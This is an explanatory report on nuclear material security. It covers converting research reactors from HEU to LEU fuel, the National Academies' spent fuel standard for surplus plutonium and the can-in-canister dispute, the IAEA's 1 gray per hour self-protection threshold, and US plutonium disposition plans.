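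The Idaho reactor is both a candidate for conversion and one of the main places to test the new fuel. GAO's *Action Needed to Approve Advanced Test Reactor Spent Fuel Plan* (2026) shows that it ran for an average of 121 days a year between 2015 and early 2025 because of its age. Its storage for used fuel will be full by about 2030, and without more space the reactor would have to stop. A long stoppage would probably delay the new fuel. The department now plans to keep the reactor running until at least the early 2050s, so conversion would still avoid decades of HEU use even if the fuel arrives late.

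Oak Ridge now intends to use a different fuel, silicide at 4.8 to 5.3 grams per cubic centimetre, because the complicated shape of its plates makes the foil especially hard to manufacture. A laboratory study found that this would work with LEU, according to Nuclear News' *Report weighs prospects for aging High Flux Isotope Reactor*, and an advisory committee endorsed making the change while replacing the reactor's pressure vessel. In 2016 the National Academies estimated that silicide in this reactor would need enrichment of 35 to 40%, but that estimate only scaled the old design and now looks too pessimistic.

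### What operators fear losing

Operators of these reactors object that LEU will reduce their neutron flux. The objection is physically sound, because the additional uranium-238 in LEU absorbs neutrons that could have gone to experiments. Running the reactor at higher power, as Missouri and Oak Ridge plan to do, can restore the flux, but the reactor then produces more heat and burns more uranium-235, and the extra uranium-235 has to fit into the same space.

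The National Academies found that many less demanding reactors had converted to fuels with up to 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre without a significant effect on performance. Reactors in the Netherlands, South Africa and Poland are among those that switched to silicide fuel. In Russia, calculations showed that the MIR.M1 test reactor could convert to a fuel of about 5 grams with no loss of performance or safety, yet Russia had no plans to convert it. Maintaining neutron flux is a real obstacle to conversion at a small number of reactors, but most of the others have little basis for citing it.

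Cost is harder to judge. In 2014 BWXT, which makes the American fuel, estimated how the price of making each assembly would change with the foil:

| Reactor | Change from HEU fuel |
|---|---|
| MIT | 5% lower |
| Advanced Test Reactor | 1% lower |
| NIST | 20% higher |
| Missouri | 28% higher |
| Oak Ridge | 81% higher |

These figures leave out the alloy, shipping and waste. They also assume that the factory would reject no more plates than it does with HEU, which nobody had shown. Oak Ridge has since chosen silicide, so its figure no longer applies, but its switch may raise costs for the other reactors. Oak Ridge accounted for about a third of the work on fuel for these reactors and Idaho for about half. The National Academies warned that if both dropped out, the price per plate for the remaining three would rise dramatically.

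The same committee suggested a faster way to reduce the danger, which was to switch reactors to existing silicide fuel enriched to between 25 and 45%. Nearly all the high-performance reactors in the United States and western Europe could have done this within about five years. The fuel would still be HEU, but a bomb made from 45% enriched uranium would take about 3.4 times as much material as one made from weapon-grade uranium. The committee calculated that the switch would avoid shipping 3.4 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium over 17 years. It assumed that the reactors would use more uranium than had recently been delivered on average, so the real saving might have been smaller. Ten more years of delay have made the suggestion look better than it did in 2016, but none of the American reactors made the switch.

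Another option is to replace old reactors with new ones designed for LEU. Even on the 2016 schedule, the American reactors will be about 65 years old on average when they convert, so some of the conversion money might be better spent on new cores with enough room for LEU fuel.

New reactors can also undo the gains from conversion. Dense fuel lets a designer pack more uranium-235 into a small core at any enrichment. Germany's FRM II, which started up in 2004, uses HEU in a high-density silicide fuel that the American programme had developed for conversions. The National Academies estimate that FRM II uses 38 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, and that converting the MIT, Missouri and NIST reactors would save 45 kilograms a year.

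## The spent fuel standard for plutonium

A government can make surplus HEU useless for weapons by mixing it with uranium-238, but it cannot do the same with plutonium. In 1994 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences proposed instead making surplus weapons plutonium roughly as hard to acquire, process and use in weapons as the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel from power reactors, a goal it called the spent fuel standard. American and Russian decisions about surplus plutonium later drew considerably on the standard, according to the National Academies' *Background* to a follow-up study.

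### Why blending does not work for plutonium

Uranium can be diluted with uranium-238, which is plentiful, but plutonium has no equivalent diluent. The *Introduction* to the National Academies' 1994 report names only plutonium-238 and plutonium-242 as isotopes that would be impractical in a weapon. Both are rare, and a government would need tonnes of them to dilute its surplus plutonium.

Using plutonium as reactor fuel changes its mix of isotopes. Weapons-grade plutonium is about 94% plutonium-239, while the plutonium in typical spent fuel is about 60%. The National Academies calculate that plutonium from spent fuel releases nearly seven times as many neutrons and about six times as much heat as weapons-grade plutonium, with about 16 times the gamma radiation at its surface. These differences make weapons harder to design, build and store, but the 1994 committee thought that even a simple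 device made from reactor-grade plutonium would certainly yield at least one or two kilotons, equal to one or two thousand tonnes of TNT.

A companion report of 1995 includes a five-step scale for such barriers, from 0 for negligible to 4 for very large. Its chapter on method, the National Academies' *Criteria for Comparing Disposition Options*, gives HEU a 0 for its isotopes, weapons-grade plutonium a 1 and typical reactor-grade plutonium a 2. Plutonium from fuel left unusually long in a reactor gets a 3. Uranium below 20% enrichment gets a 4, a score that no plutonium mixture the panel considered relevant reaches. The scale ranks HEU ahead of weapons-grade plutonium, apparently because the panel gave weight to the difficulty of design. FOM2 ranks the two materials in the same order, and FOM1 reverses it.

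Chemical dilution is also a limited remedy. On the same scale, the chemical barrier is 0 for plutonium metal, 1 for the pure oxide, 2 for MOX and 4 for spent fuel. The panel explained that the jump from 2 to 4 comes mainly from the radiation, which forces anyone separating the plutonium to work by remote control, rather than from the chemistry itself. For this reason, *Long-Term Disposition*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1994 report, concluded that chemical barriers alone could not meet the standard. Meeting it also required bulk, radiation or some other physical obstacle.

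Owners can also sell downblended uranium at a profit, but in the 1990s plutonium fuel cost more than uranium fuel even if the plutonium was free, because plutonium is toxic and needs so much security during manufacture. The committee therefore treated the cost of dealing with plutonium as an investment in security.

### A floor and a ceiling

The case for the standard depends on quantities. The United States expected to have about 50 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium by 2005. The world's civil stock was growing by 60 to 70 tonnes a year, and most of it was in spent fuel. The committee expected spent fuel to contain more than 1,000 tonnes of plutonium during the decades when governments would be disposing of the weapons surplus.

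The standard is a minimum because weapons plutonium that is more accessible than the plutonium in spent fuel would remain a special danger and need its own safeguards indefinitely. Once it is about as inaccessible as the plutonium in spent fuel, it adds little to the existing risk.

The spent fuel standard is also an upper limit on what is worth doing to the plutonium. Burning weapons plutonium once in a reactor destroys between 20 and 80% of it, depending on the reactor and fuel, so 10 to 40 tonnes would remain from a stock of 50. The committee thought the exact figure hardly mattered when there were more than 1,000 tonnes elsewhere. Eliminating nearly all of the plutonium, which the committee suggested might mean leaving only a few grams in a truckload of waste, would require repeated reprocessing or something as exotic as launching it into space. This would add little security unless governments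 did the same with all civil plutonium.

Trying to exceed the standard can raise the risk, because the plutonium stays in a usable form while engineers develop a better method. The 1995 panel measured this exposure in kilogram-years, the average quantity in a given form multiplied by the time it stays in that form. Fifty tonnes kept as weapon cores add 50,000 kilogram-years every year, so waiting ten more years for a more thorough method adds 500,000 kilogram-years.

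The case for protecting weapons plutonium no more than spent fuel is stronger against theft than against a state taking back its own plutonium. A thief who finds weapons plutonium too difficult can turn to civil spent fuel, so further protection achieves little. A nuclear-armed state may prefer its old weapons-grade material because it could use it in existing designs without new nuclear tests. The panel that reviewed the standard in 2000 recognised this advantage but rated it only moderately important.

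In one part of its report, the committee wanted the plutonium to be "roughly as inaccessible" as that in spent fuel, and in another, "at least as inaccessible". The first wording became the accepted one. The 1995 panel added that the standard does not require any particular combination of radiation, isotopes and dilution, so a form of plutonium can be weaker than spent fuel in one respect if it is stronger in another.

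Turning plutonium into spent fuel is therefore only one way to meet the spent fuel standard. The committee's other leading candidate was vitrification, which means melting the plutonium together with highly radioactive waste into large glass logs. A typical log would have been about three times as heavy as a fuel assembly, with about a third of the radiation. The plutonium would still have been weapons-grade, but the 1995 panel did not think this decisive, because bomb-makers could use the plutonium in spent fuel too. The committee rejected stopping at "spiking", in which a reactor irradiates the plutonium for only a few months, because this would provide some radiation quickly but not an adequate long-term barrier.

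### Why only the material's own barriers count

Another panel applied the standard to the Energy Department's plans, in the National Academy of Sciences' *The Spent-Fuel Standard for Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium* (2000). It counted only barriers intrinsic to the smallest item that someone could remove from storage or transport without cutting or other processing so extensive that only the host state could realistically do it there. For ordinary spent fuel, that item is the fuel assembly. The cask around it does not count, because thieves could get past it too quickly, and neither do vaults, fences, alarms or guards.

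The panel pointed out that without this rule, even weapon cores would meet the standard if they were kept in a strong enough vault. It added that the United States would never accept indefinite storage of such cores in Russia as an adequate solution, whatever the safeguards.

This is a convincing case for judging the material separately, but it does not show how strong the material's barriers should be. That depends on the comparison with spent fuel, which the panel did not consider adequately self-protecting. The panel therefore called the standard necessary but not sufficient, because material that meets it still needs guards.

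Until separated plutonium reaches the spent fuel standard, it should have, as far as possible, the same security and accounting as intact nuclear weapons. The committee called this the stored weapons standard. It also held that no method was worth pursuing unless it was safer overall than leaving the plutonium in storage, and warned that this condition might not be easy to meet in the Russia of 1994.

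The rule about intrinsic barriers fits one of the 1994 options poorly. The committee thought burying plutonium in deep boreholes might prove as attractive as the reactor and glass options. But the main obstacle to recovering the plutonium would be the depth of the hole, not anything in the material or its packaging. Under a strict reading of the 2000 definition, the borehole would count for little, even though plutonium buried in one might be harder to steal than a fuel assembly in a storage pool.

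### Weighing eleven barriers

The 2000 panel listed eleven barriers across the three stages of acquiring the plutonium, separating it and using it in a weapon. For each one it judged how important the barrier was against a host state, theft for another state and theft for a subnational group. Six of these ratings appear near the start of this reference, and the other five are:

| Intrinsic barrier | Stage | Host state | Theft for a state | Theft for a group |
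|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of shedding bulk and radiation at the site | Acquire | Zero to low | High | High |
| Signs by which others detect the theft | Acquire | Zero to moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Quantity of material to process | Process | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | High |
| Hazards to those doing the processing | Process | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Isotopes that differ from weapons-grade | Use | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

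The first row shows the largest difference between a host state and a thief. A host state can take the whole item to a suitable plant. Thieves who could leave most of the weight and radiation behind would find every later step easier, including transport and hiding.

Isotopic composition, by contrast, matters least to a subnational group, because such a group would accept a low yield. The panel therefore gave it relatively little weight, although it is the property that most clearly separates civil plutonium from weapons plutonium.

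The panel next rated each proposed form's barriers as better than, comparable to, worse than or much worse than those of ordinary spent fuel. It gave the three threats equal weight because it expected their relative importance to change over time. It refused to turn the comparison into a formula, arguing that experienced judgement would be hard to replace when so many properties could offset one another. The 1995 panel had looked for a single index of risk and found no defensible way to calculate one.

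Neither panel's method implies that disposed plutonium will soon be stolen. The 2000 panel expected thieves to prefer separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium as long as these were available. It still wanted governments to begin disposing of plutonium, because the work would take decades.

### The forms side by side

The figures come from the National Academies' *Evaluating Pu Disposition Forms Against the Standard*. The panel compared ordinary spent fuel 30 years after it left the reactor with new forms ten years after their creation, the ages it expected them to be in about 2020. Doses are in rem, which reflects biological harm and is about equal to the rad for gamma rays. The last column shows how many items would hold 8 kilograms of plutonium, the IAEA's figure for one explosive.

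| Form | Mass of one item | Plutonium in one item | Dose rate at one metre | Items holding 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spent fuel assembly | 250 to 670 kg | 2.5 to 6 kg | 500 to 800 rem/hour | 2 to 4 |
| Spent MOX assembly | 250 to 670 kg | About 5 to 20 kg | 1,000 to 1,500 rem/hour | 1 or 2 |
| Spent CANDU MOX assembly | 24 kg | About 0.3 kg | About 50 rem/hour | About 24 |
| CANFLEX rack | About 1,000 kg | About 17 kg | 700 rem/hour | 1 |
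| Can-in-canister | About 2,500 kg | 29.4 kg | About 500 rem/hour | 1 |

Spent MOX looks exactly like ordinary spent fuel, but it is typically 2 to 3% plutonium instead of about 1%, because it starts with plutonium and one pass through a reactor leaves much of it behind. A single large MOX assembly could hold enough plutonium for a bomb, whereas a thief would need two ordinary assemblies. The MOX assembly would also be about twice as radioactive, partly because it is 20 years younger in this comparison.

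CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, use fuel in many small assemblies, each half a metre long. Spent CANDU MOX is about 1.4% plutonium, so the total weight a thief would need to steal doesn't make it harder to protect than ordinary spent fuel. But a single assembly weighs only 24 kilograms, so one person could move it, and its radiation is about a tenth as strong as that of an ordinary spent fuel assembly.

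The utility Ontario Hydro proposed CANFLEX to correct this. It would leave slightly modified fuel in the reactor longer, which produces more fission products, and then fasten 40 assemblies into a welded rack weighing about a tonne. Each assembly is portable on its own, so the rack's weight protects them only while it stays intact. Nobody had developed the idea further by 2000.

The choice of ages favours the new forms. At 30 years old, the canister would give off about 315 rem per hour, or 40 to 60% of the dose from ordinary fuel of the same age. The panel's choice is still reasonable, because a thief in 2020 would have encountered the objects at their ages that year. Most of the gamma radiation from all of them during this period comes from caesium-137, a fission product that loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so forms that gave off similar doses in 2020 would continue to do so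 for decades, at least roughly.

### The can-in-canister dispute

The committee had originally imagined dissolving plutonium throughout radioactive glass. The Energy Department found this difficult at its Savannah River plant because the waste glass already in use there could not hold enough plutonium, and a glass that could would have to be processed at about 1,475°C. The caesium that was supposed to provide the radiation evaporates above 1,200°C, so it would have escaped from the melt.

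The department's alternative kept the plutonium separate from the radioactive glass. Workers would put the plutonium into ceramic pucks containing no fission products, seal 20 pucks in each steel can, and mount 28 cans in a frame inside a canister three metres tall. They would then pour molten radioactive glass around the cans. The ceramic would hold the plutonium durably, workers could make the pucks without heavy shielding, and the waste plant could keep using its existing glass. Disposing of 50 tonnes of plutonium would take 1,701 canisters.

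This design does well when the canister is measured as a whole. A canister weighs four to ten times as much as an ordinary fuel assembly, its overall plutonium content is close to 1%, and its radiation is within the range for spent fuel. In *The spent fuel standard* (1999), the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which led the design work, concluded that the plutonium would be less accessible than the plutonium in spent fuel. The laboratory accused critics of interpreting the standard too narrowly instead of considering the total effect of the barriers.

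These averages don't show how the plutonium and fission products were arranged. In spent fuel, both are mixed in the same ceramic, so a thief who takes the plutonium has to take the radiation with it. In the canister, the plutonium was in pucks inside cans, and the fission products were in the surrounding glass. The pucks were 10.5% plutonium, just above the Energy Department's present 10% limit for low-grade solids, and the cans were portable and only weakly radioactive. If thieves could separate the cans from the glass at the site, they could leave most of the bulk and nearly all of the radiation behind.

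A team at Sandia National Laboratories had studied this possibility in 1996 by playing the attackers. It concluded that knowledgeable people might separate the cans from an early version of the design quite quickly. Livermore accepted that the early version might have been vulnerable but argued that its sturdier replacement was not, because taking it apart would take more time than thieves could expect to have. Some members of the Sandia team briefly examined the new design in 2000. They saw steps consistent with high resistance but had no detailed analysis or test results to confirm it, and they thought both were necessary.

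The National Academies panel considered how an attempt to remove the cans of plutonium from the canister might end. At one extreme, the thieves would still have an object heavier than a fuel assembly and about as radioactive as before, or they would damage the ceramic so badly that they could not collect enough of it. Livermore thought such damage was the most likely outcome. In either case, the canister would protect the plutonium about as well as spent fuel does. At the other extreme, the thieves would leave with the cans alone, and the canister would protect the plutonium much less well than spent fuel does. The panel found no adequate basis for deciding between these outcomes and asked for a programme of analysis and physical tests.

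The panel was right not to accept Livermore's argument about the barriers' total effect at that stage. Adding up barriers makes sense when a thief has to overcome each of them. A thief who freed the cans would avoid both the canister's weight and its radiation, so high scores for both could not make up for a weak connection between the glass and the plutonium. But Sandia's finding applied to a design that Livermore had already replaced, so it did not show that the new one would fail.

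The radiation barrier was also uncertain because the process for extracting the caesium from waste tanks at Savannah River had failed, and a replacement was not expected before about 2010. The panel therefore called the barrier comparable only if enough caesium became available. The standard treats radiation as a property of the material, but in practice it depended on the success of a separate waste programme.

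### What the panel decided

The panel found that spent MOX from ordinary power reactors meets the standard, standard CANDU MOX does not, and CANFLEX is marginal. It made its verdict on the can-in-canister form depend on further work. Apart from the barriers listed here, the panel rated each form comparable to spent fuel:

| Form | Better than spent fuel | Worse | Much worse | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
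| Spent MOX | Detecting a theft; hazards of processing | Plutonium concentration; quantity to process | None | Meets the standard |
| Spent CANDU MOX | None | Radiation to thieves; detecting a theft; hazards of processing | Mass and bulk | Does not meet it |
| CANFLEX rack | Isotopes | Shedding bulk and radiation at the site; quantity to process | None | Marginal |
| Can-in-canister | Mass and bulk; difficulty of taking it apart | Quantity to process | Isotopes | Depends on the two open questions |

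Two questions about the canister remained open: whether thieves could separate the cans at the site, and whether outsiders could detect the later processing. The panel judged that this processing would be harder to detect than the processing of spent fuel, mainly because the ceramic contains no fission products that could escape and reveal the work. It thought additives in the canister or ceramic could probably make the processing as easy to detect as that of spent fuel, and possibly easier.

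The panel noted that, for spent MOX, the two weaker barriers were on average about half a level more important than the two stronger ones. This matches the ratings if zero is scored as 0, low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, with ranges scored at their midpoint. The weaker barriers then average 2.25 across the three threats, and the stronger ones average 1.83.

The same numbers give a rough score for every form. Each "better" adds a barrier's importance against all three threats, each "worse" subtracts it, and each "much worse" subtracts it twice. Spent MOX scores −2.5, CANFLEX −8.5 and standard CANDU MOX, which failed, −25, in agreement with the panel's verdicts. The canister scores −8 if both open questions come out comparable. If they do not, it could score anywhere from −1.5, slightly better than spent MOX, to −27.5, slightly worse than standard CANDU MOX. The panel did not calculate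 these totals, and counting "much worse" twice is arbitrary, but the range shows why the panel would not give a verdict without tests.

Some of the closer judgements could have gone the other way. The panel rated the same 1.8% plutonium concentration in CANFLEX as comparable to spent fuel for theft but worse for processing. If it had rated the concentration worse for theft as well, CANFLEX's score would have dropped to −15, which would have been hard to describe as marginal. Spent MOX also passes only because the standard requires barriers roughly as high as those of ordinary spent fuel. If each barrier had to be at least as high, spent MOX would fail on the amount of plutonium, one of the properties that matter most to a thief.

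The panel suggested several changes in case the canister failed its tests. Engineers could strengthen the frame, dilute the plutonium further or put caesium into the ceramic itself. They could also replace the stacked pucks with small pellets spread through the glass, which would bring the canister closer to the mixture the earlier committee had first imagined. All of these changes would make the canister harder to manufacture, and some would raise costs, but the panel repeated the committee's view that security should come before cost.

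A later National Academies committee wrote, without qualification, that immobilising plutonium with high-level radioactive waste meets the spent fuel standard. The 1995 panel had reached that conclusion about plutonium mixed throughout the glass, but the 2000 panel had left open whether the can-in-canister design met the standard.

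## How well radiation protects spent fuel from theft

The IAEA's security recommendations allow sites to guard spent fuel less strictly if it is radioactive enough. The threshold is 1 gray per hour, measured one metre from the fuel without shielding. A gray is 100 rads, or about 100 rem for the gamma rays that spent fuel gives off. Specialists often call fuel above this threshold self-protecting. Studies since 2005 suggest that 1 gray per hour would not physically stop a determined thief, but the IAEA and American regulators have kept the threshold.

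### The 1 gray per hour rule

Under the footnotes to the IAEA's table of protection categories, which the NRC reproduces, fuel that was in Category I or II before it went into a reactor may drop one category while its radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour. Once the radiation fades to that level or below, the material counts as unirradiated again. A store of used HEU fuel that still contains 6 kilograms of uranium-235 can therefore start in Category II and move up to Category I as its radiation fades. Its owner then has to strengthen security, perhaps long after the reactor has closed.

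Ordinary power reactor fuel starts in Category III, and the IAEA recommends Category II after use. Taken literally, the table's footnotes would eventually put a single old assembly in Category I, because its plutonium would count as unirradiated and usually exceed 2 kilograms. Governments may choose another category for irradiated fuel because the IAEA based this part of the table on international transport.

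American law uses the same threshold differently, to exempt material from the main Category I requirements. Under NRC's *§ 73.6 Exemptions for certain quantities and kinds of special nuclear material*, the exemption applies to material with a dose rate above 1 gray per hour at one metre from any accessible surface. The nuclear material must also be "not readily separable" from whatever makes it radioactive, which the IAEA's footnote does not require. The can-in-canister design for surplus plutonium could have failed this condition if thieves were able to remove the plutonium cans from the radioactive glass.

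The American section dates from November 1975. *Improving RR Security* (Dalnoki-Veress, 2009), a presentation on research reactors, gives the same year and describes the rule's purpose as psychological, in that the prospect of a high dose is supposed to deter thieves. Neither the American rule nor the IAEA's table gives a reason for setting the threshold at 1 gray per hour rather than, say, 2 or 5.

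### What self-protection can mean

Radiation might scare a thief away, kill the thief some time after the theft, or disable the thief during it. These effects require very different doses, so a fuel assembly can be "self-protecting" in one sense but not in the others.

Whether radiation deters a thief depends on what the thief knows and wants. An employee who hopes to sell stolen fuel and enjoy the money may be deterred by a dose well below the lethal level, but a person who expects to die for a cause may accept any dose that leaves enough time to finish.

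Without treatment, a whole-body dose of about 4 or 5 grays kills roughly half of the people who receive it, usually within two months. Someone standing a metre from fuel just at the threshold would receive that dose in four or five hours. Anyone touching the fuel would receive it sooner, since the National Academies panel on plutonium put the dose rate at the surface of a typical large assembly at about eight times the rate at one metre. But a death weeks later does not prevent the theft, and other members of a group could keep working with the material.

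Disabling someone during the theft takes a far larger dose in a far shorter time. Of the three effects, only this one would physically stop a thief who did not care about survival. An older NRC paper on research reactors applied this stricter test. It gave the dose rate from their used fuel as generally less than 200 rem per hour at three feet, and frequently less than 100, and called it "doubtful" that such fuel could incapacitate an adversary.

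### The case for a higher threshold

In 2005 Coates and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tried to calculate the dose rate that would disable a thief. As Dalnoki-Veress summarises their method, fuel is self-protecting if:

ε(T) × T < S

T is the time a person has spent on the task, and S is the time the task would take a healthy person. The person's efficiency, ε(T), falls as their total dose rises. The left side is the useful work done so far, measured by how long it would take a healthy person. If the left side never reaches S, the person cannot finish the task.

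In a scenario that Dalnoki-Veress calls realistic, disabling thieves before they finish would take a dose rate of about 100 grays per hour, a hundred times the official threshold. That figure depends on the total dose assumed to disable someone and on how long the task takes. If the same total dose disables a person regardless of how quickly they receive it, a task that takes twice as long needs only half the dose rate. So no single threshold can suit every kind of fuel and every building, and anything that slows thieves down also makes the radiation more effective.

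These assumptions are uncertain, because few people have received such doses and there is little evidence of how well they could still work. The 100-gray figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. It would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred to justify treating 1 gray per hour as disabling, which is much less plausible.

Bathke and colleagues at the American weapons laboratories made a smaller change, raising the self-protecting dose rate in their figure of merit from 100 to 500 rads per hour. They cited the Oak Ridge study and a 2007 Energy Department review, but the new rate is still a twentieth of the Oak Ridge one, and their 2009 paper does not explain the gap. However, the Oak Ridge calculation concerns whether a person can finish a task, while the figure of merit counts radiation as one of several things that make a material less useful, partly because it makes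 handling harder.

The version of the figure of merit for thieves without shielded facilities also takes account of an item's weight. Its dose term is (N/10)(D/500)^3.32, where N is the weight in kilograms and D the dose rate in rads per hour. Setting this term equal to 1 gives the dose rate at which radiation and weight together make the item unattractive:

D = 500 × (10/N)^0.301

The table applies this to three items from the National Academies' comparison of plutonium forms. Pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors are the two most common kinds of power reactor.

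| Item | Weight | Dose rate needed | Actual dose rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised-water assembly | 670 kg | About 140 rad/hour | 800 at 30 years old |
| Boiling-water assembly | 250 kg | About 190 rad/hour | 500 at 30 years old |
| CANDU MOX assembly | 24 kg | About 380 rad/hour | About 50 at 10 years old |

The laboratories' formula comes fairly close to the old threshold of 100 for the heaviest assembly, but requires nearly four times as much radiation for an item that one person could carry. The weighting is a convention, like the formula's other anchors, but the official rule is flawed because it accepts the same dose rate from an object weighing a few kilograms as from one weighing more than half a tonne.

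### How long power reactor fuel stays radioactive

Most of the gamma radiation from spent power reactor fuel comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years. The dose rate after t more years is therefore:

Later dose rate = present dose rate × 2^(−t/30)

The National Academies panel's typical pressurised-water assembly gives off 800 rem per hour at one metre when it is 30 years old. The dose rate halves every 30 years, so it takes about 20 more years to fall to the weapons laboratories' figure of 500. The boiling-water assembly starts at 500 and takes about 70 years to fall to the IAEA's figure of 100.

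| Age since leaving the reactor | Pressurised-water assembly | Boiling-water assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1,430 rem/hour | 890 rem/hour |
| 30 years | 800 | 500 |
| 50 years | 500 | 310 |
| 100 years | 160 | 100 |

According to the panel, caesium-137 dominates the radiation from spent fuel that is 5 to 100 years old. Younger fuel is more radioactive than the formula predicts because it also contains fission products that decay faster. The pressurised-water assembly's dose rate would fall to 100 rem per hour at about 120 years, which is outside the range, so that date is only a rough extrapolation.

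Even at five years old, neither assembly gives off more than about a seventh of the Oak Ridge level of 100 grays per hour. By that standard, typical power reactor fuel cannot disable a thief at any age in the range, so its weight and low plutonium concentration have to provide most of the protection.

The panel's assemblies represented fuel that left American reactors around 1990. A boiling-water assembly of that age fell to 500 rem per hour in about 2020 and now gives off about 440. It is already below the laboratories' threshold but will stay above the regulators' until about 2090. The panel assumed that reactors had drawn 33 megawatt-days of energy from each kilogram of fuel, whereas Bathke and colleagues give 45 to 50 as typical of American fuel by 2009. Caesium-137 builds up roughly in proportion to the energy produced, so radiation from the newer fuel should take about 13 to 18 years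 longer to fall to any given level.

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,110 years, so more than 99% of it will remain when the caesium has lost nine tenths of its radioactivity.

### Small fuel from research reactors

Research reactor fuel is harder to protect with radiation. *Characteristics and Dose Levels for Spent Reactor Fuels* (2007), a follow-up from Oak Ridge, describes smaller assemblies as a challenge for self-protection because they give off a lower dose and are easier to handle. Their higher enrichment also makes them more desirable to steal.

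Dalnoki-Veress, who worked at a non-proliferation research centre in Monterey, California, calculated how quickly the radiation from this fuel fades for a common type of assembly with 19 flat plates. One program modelled the build-up and decay of radioactive isotopes in the plates, and another calculated the gamma-ray dose a metre away. Dalnoki-Veress repeated the calculation for fuel that had spent between one month and a year in the reactor.

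For a research reactor assembly irradiated for 150 days, the dose rate one month after it leaves the reactor is about 24 times the rate at ten months. Power reactor fuel that is a few decades old loses only about 2% of its radiation over nine months. The research fuel's dose rate falls faster because much of its early radiation comes from fission products with half-lives of days to months, and because an assembly that has spent less time in a reactor has built up less long-lived caesium.

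Dalnoki-Veress found that a typical assembly stays above 10 grays per hour for less than five months, and recommended removing the fuel about five months after irradiation, or preferably sooner. Ten grays per hour is ten times the official threshold but only a tenth of the Oak Ridge level, so by the Oak Ridge level the fuel stops disabling thieves before the five months are up. Dalnoki-Veress accepted that 100 grays per hour would be more appropriate for effective self-protection, and that HEU fuel would then have to be removed immediately.

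Five months is therefore best read as a compromise, and even that would be hard to meet. Spent fuel is most dangerous to the people who load and transport it soon after it leaves the reactor. Dalnoki-Veress points out that safety staff want the dose from fuel to be as low as possible, while anyone relying on self-protection wants it as high as possible. Removing the fuel also requires a cask, a route and a recipient willing to take it. The HEU stayed at the Michigan and Venezuelan reactors for years or decades before it was removed.

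The recommendation is more persuasive as a warning against delay. Used HEU fuel loses most of its radiation in its first year but remains highly enriched, so waiting makes it easier to steal without making it less useful in a weapon. Converting the reactor to LEU solves the problem for future fuel, because LEU is unsuitable for a bomb even after its radiation has faded.

### What radiation still adds

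Radiation is still useful as a barrier when the dose is too low to disable anyone. Thieves have to plan around it, bring protection and limit the time each person spends near the fuel. These precautions add people, weight and delay, which give guards and police more chances to intervene.

Radiation also makes stolen material easier to find. HEU gives off little radiation, so detectors can miss it, but a spent fuel assembly is a strong source of gamma rays. The hazard continues after the theft, because anyone who wants the plutonium has to separate it from the fission products by remote control.

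Raising the threshold to 100 grays per hour would also create a practical problem if the IAEA left the rest of its table alone. Nearly all of the world's spent power reactor fuel would count as unirradiated, and most assemblies would each hold enough plutonium for Category I. Sites would then have to guard half-tonne assemblies as strictly as separated plutonium, which is much easier to steal and use. American power reactors alone had discharged about 107,000 assemblies by 1994, according to the National Academies.

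The better criticism is that the rule treats radiation as a substitute for guards. A site gets the full reduction in required security at 1.1 grays per hour and none at 0.9, although the difference would hardly matter to a thief. Regulators could keep a radiation criterion but also require the fuel to be heavy, or refuse the reduction for HEU in portable pieces. Either change would tighten security where radiation is weakest as a barrier, without moving every old power reactor assembly into the top category.

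### The rules in 2026

The threshold has not changed, despite research that challenges it. The Oak Ridge follow-up of 2007 still gave 100 rem per hour as the current guidance, two years after the laboratory's own study had pointed to a far higher figure. In 2009, Dalnoki-Veress described the 1 gray rule from the fourth revision of the IAEA's recommendations, and noted that Edwin Lyman and Frank von Hippel had criticised it the year before. The fifth revision, which the NRC uses for its export rules, has the same threshold.

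The NRC last amended its domestic exemption in 2021 and kept the threshold at 1 gray per hour. The same section of NRC rules also exempts material at research reactors from the main Category I rules, whatever its dose rate, so those sites follow other requirements. In June 2026, the NRC proposed changing how sites protect Category II material, but it did not mention revising the radiation threshold in its discussion of those changes.

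The proposal would also loosen security at some sites that store spent fuel. Many American power companies keep spent fuel in dry casks, sometimes at sites where the reactor has closed. The NRC would let more of these storage sites follow rules written for storage instead of for operating reactors, and they would no longer have to defend against the "design basis threat", the standard attack that reactor guards must be able to defeat. The agency reasons that sabotage would do less harm where there is no working reactor and all the fuel is in robust casks.

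That reasoning is sound for sabotage, because fuel that has lost much of its radioactivity has less to release. But the same decay removes a barrier to theft, so the risk of theft rises somewhat over a century of storage. A company that stores fuel for that long should set out in its security plan how protection against theft will increase as the caesium decays.

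## What has been done with surplus plutonium

Since 2000 the United States has tried three plans for its surplus weapons plutonium and has completed none of them. It first planned to use most of the plutonium as fuel in power reactors, which would have met the spent fuel standard. It then chose to dilute and bury the plutonium, which costs less but does not meet the standard. Since May 2025 it has been trying to pass about 20 tonnes to companies that are developing new reactors.

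The government has declared about 61.5 tonnes of plutonium surplus. According to the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Energy's Plans for Disposal of Surplus Plutonium* (2020), about 11 tonnes of this is in used fuel or was once reserved for research reactors, and the government had already buried 3.2 tonnes of scraps and residues. The argument is about the rest, which consists of weapon cores (pits), other metal and oxide.

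### The MOX plant

In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium. The United States planned to turn some of its plutonium into MOX fuel and immobilise the rest with radioactive waste, but it dropped immobilisation in 2002. That left little practical reason to settle the open questions about the can-in-canister design.

For the MOX route, workers at Los Alamos would take pits apart and convert the metal to oxide. A new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina would mix the plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make fuel for commercial reactors.

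Under a 2002 law, the plant was due to make its first tonne of fuel by the end of 2009 and to finish all 34 tonnes by January 2019. If it fell behind, the Energy Department would owe South Carolina up to $100 million a year until the plant caught up or the department began removing at least a tonne of plutonium from the state each year. By 2016 the plant was still unfinished, and no operator of a commercial power station had formally agreed to take the fuel.

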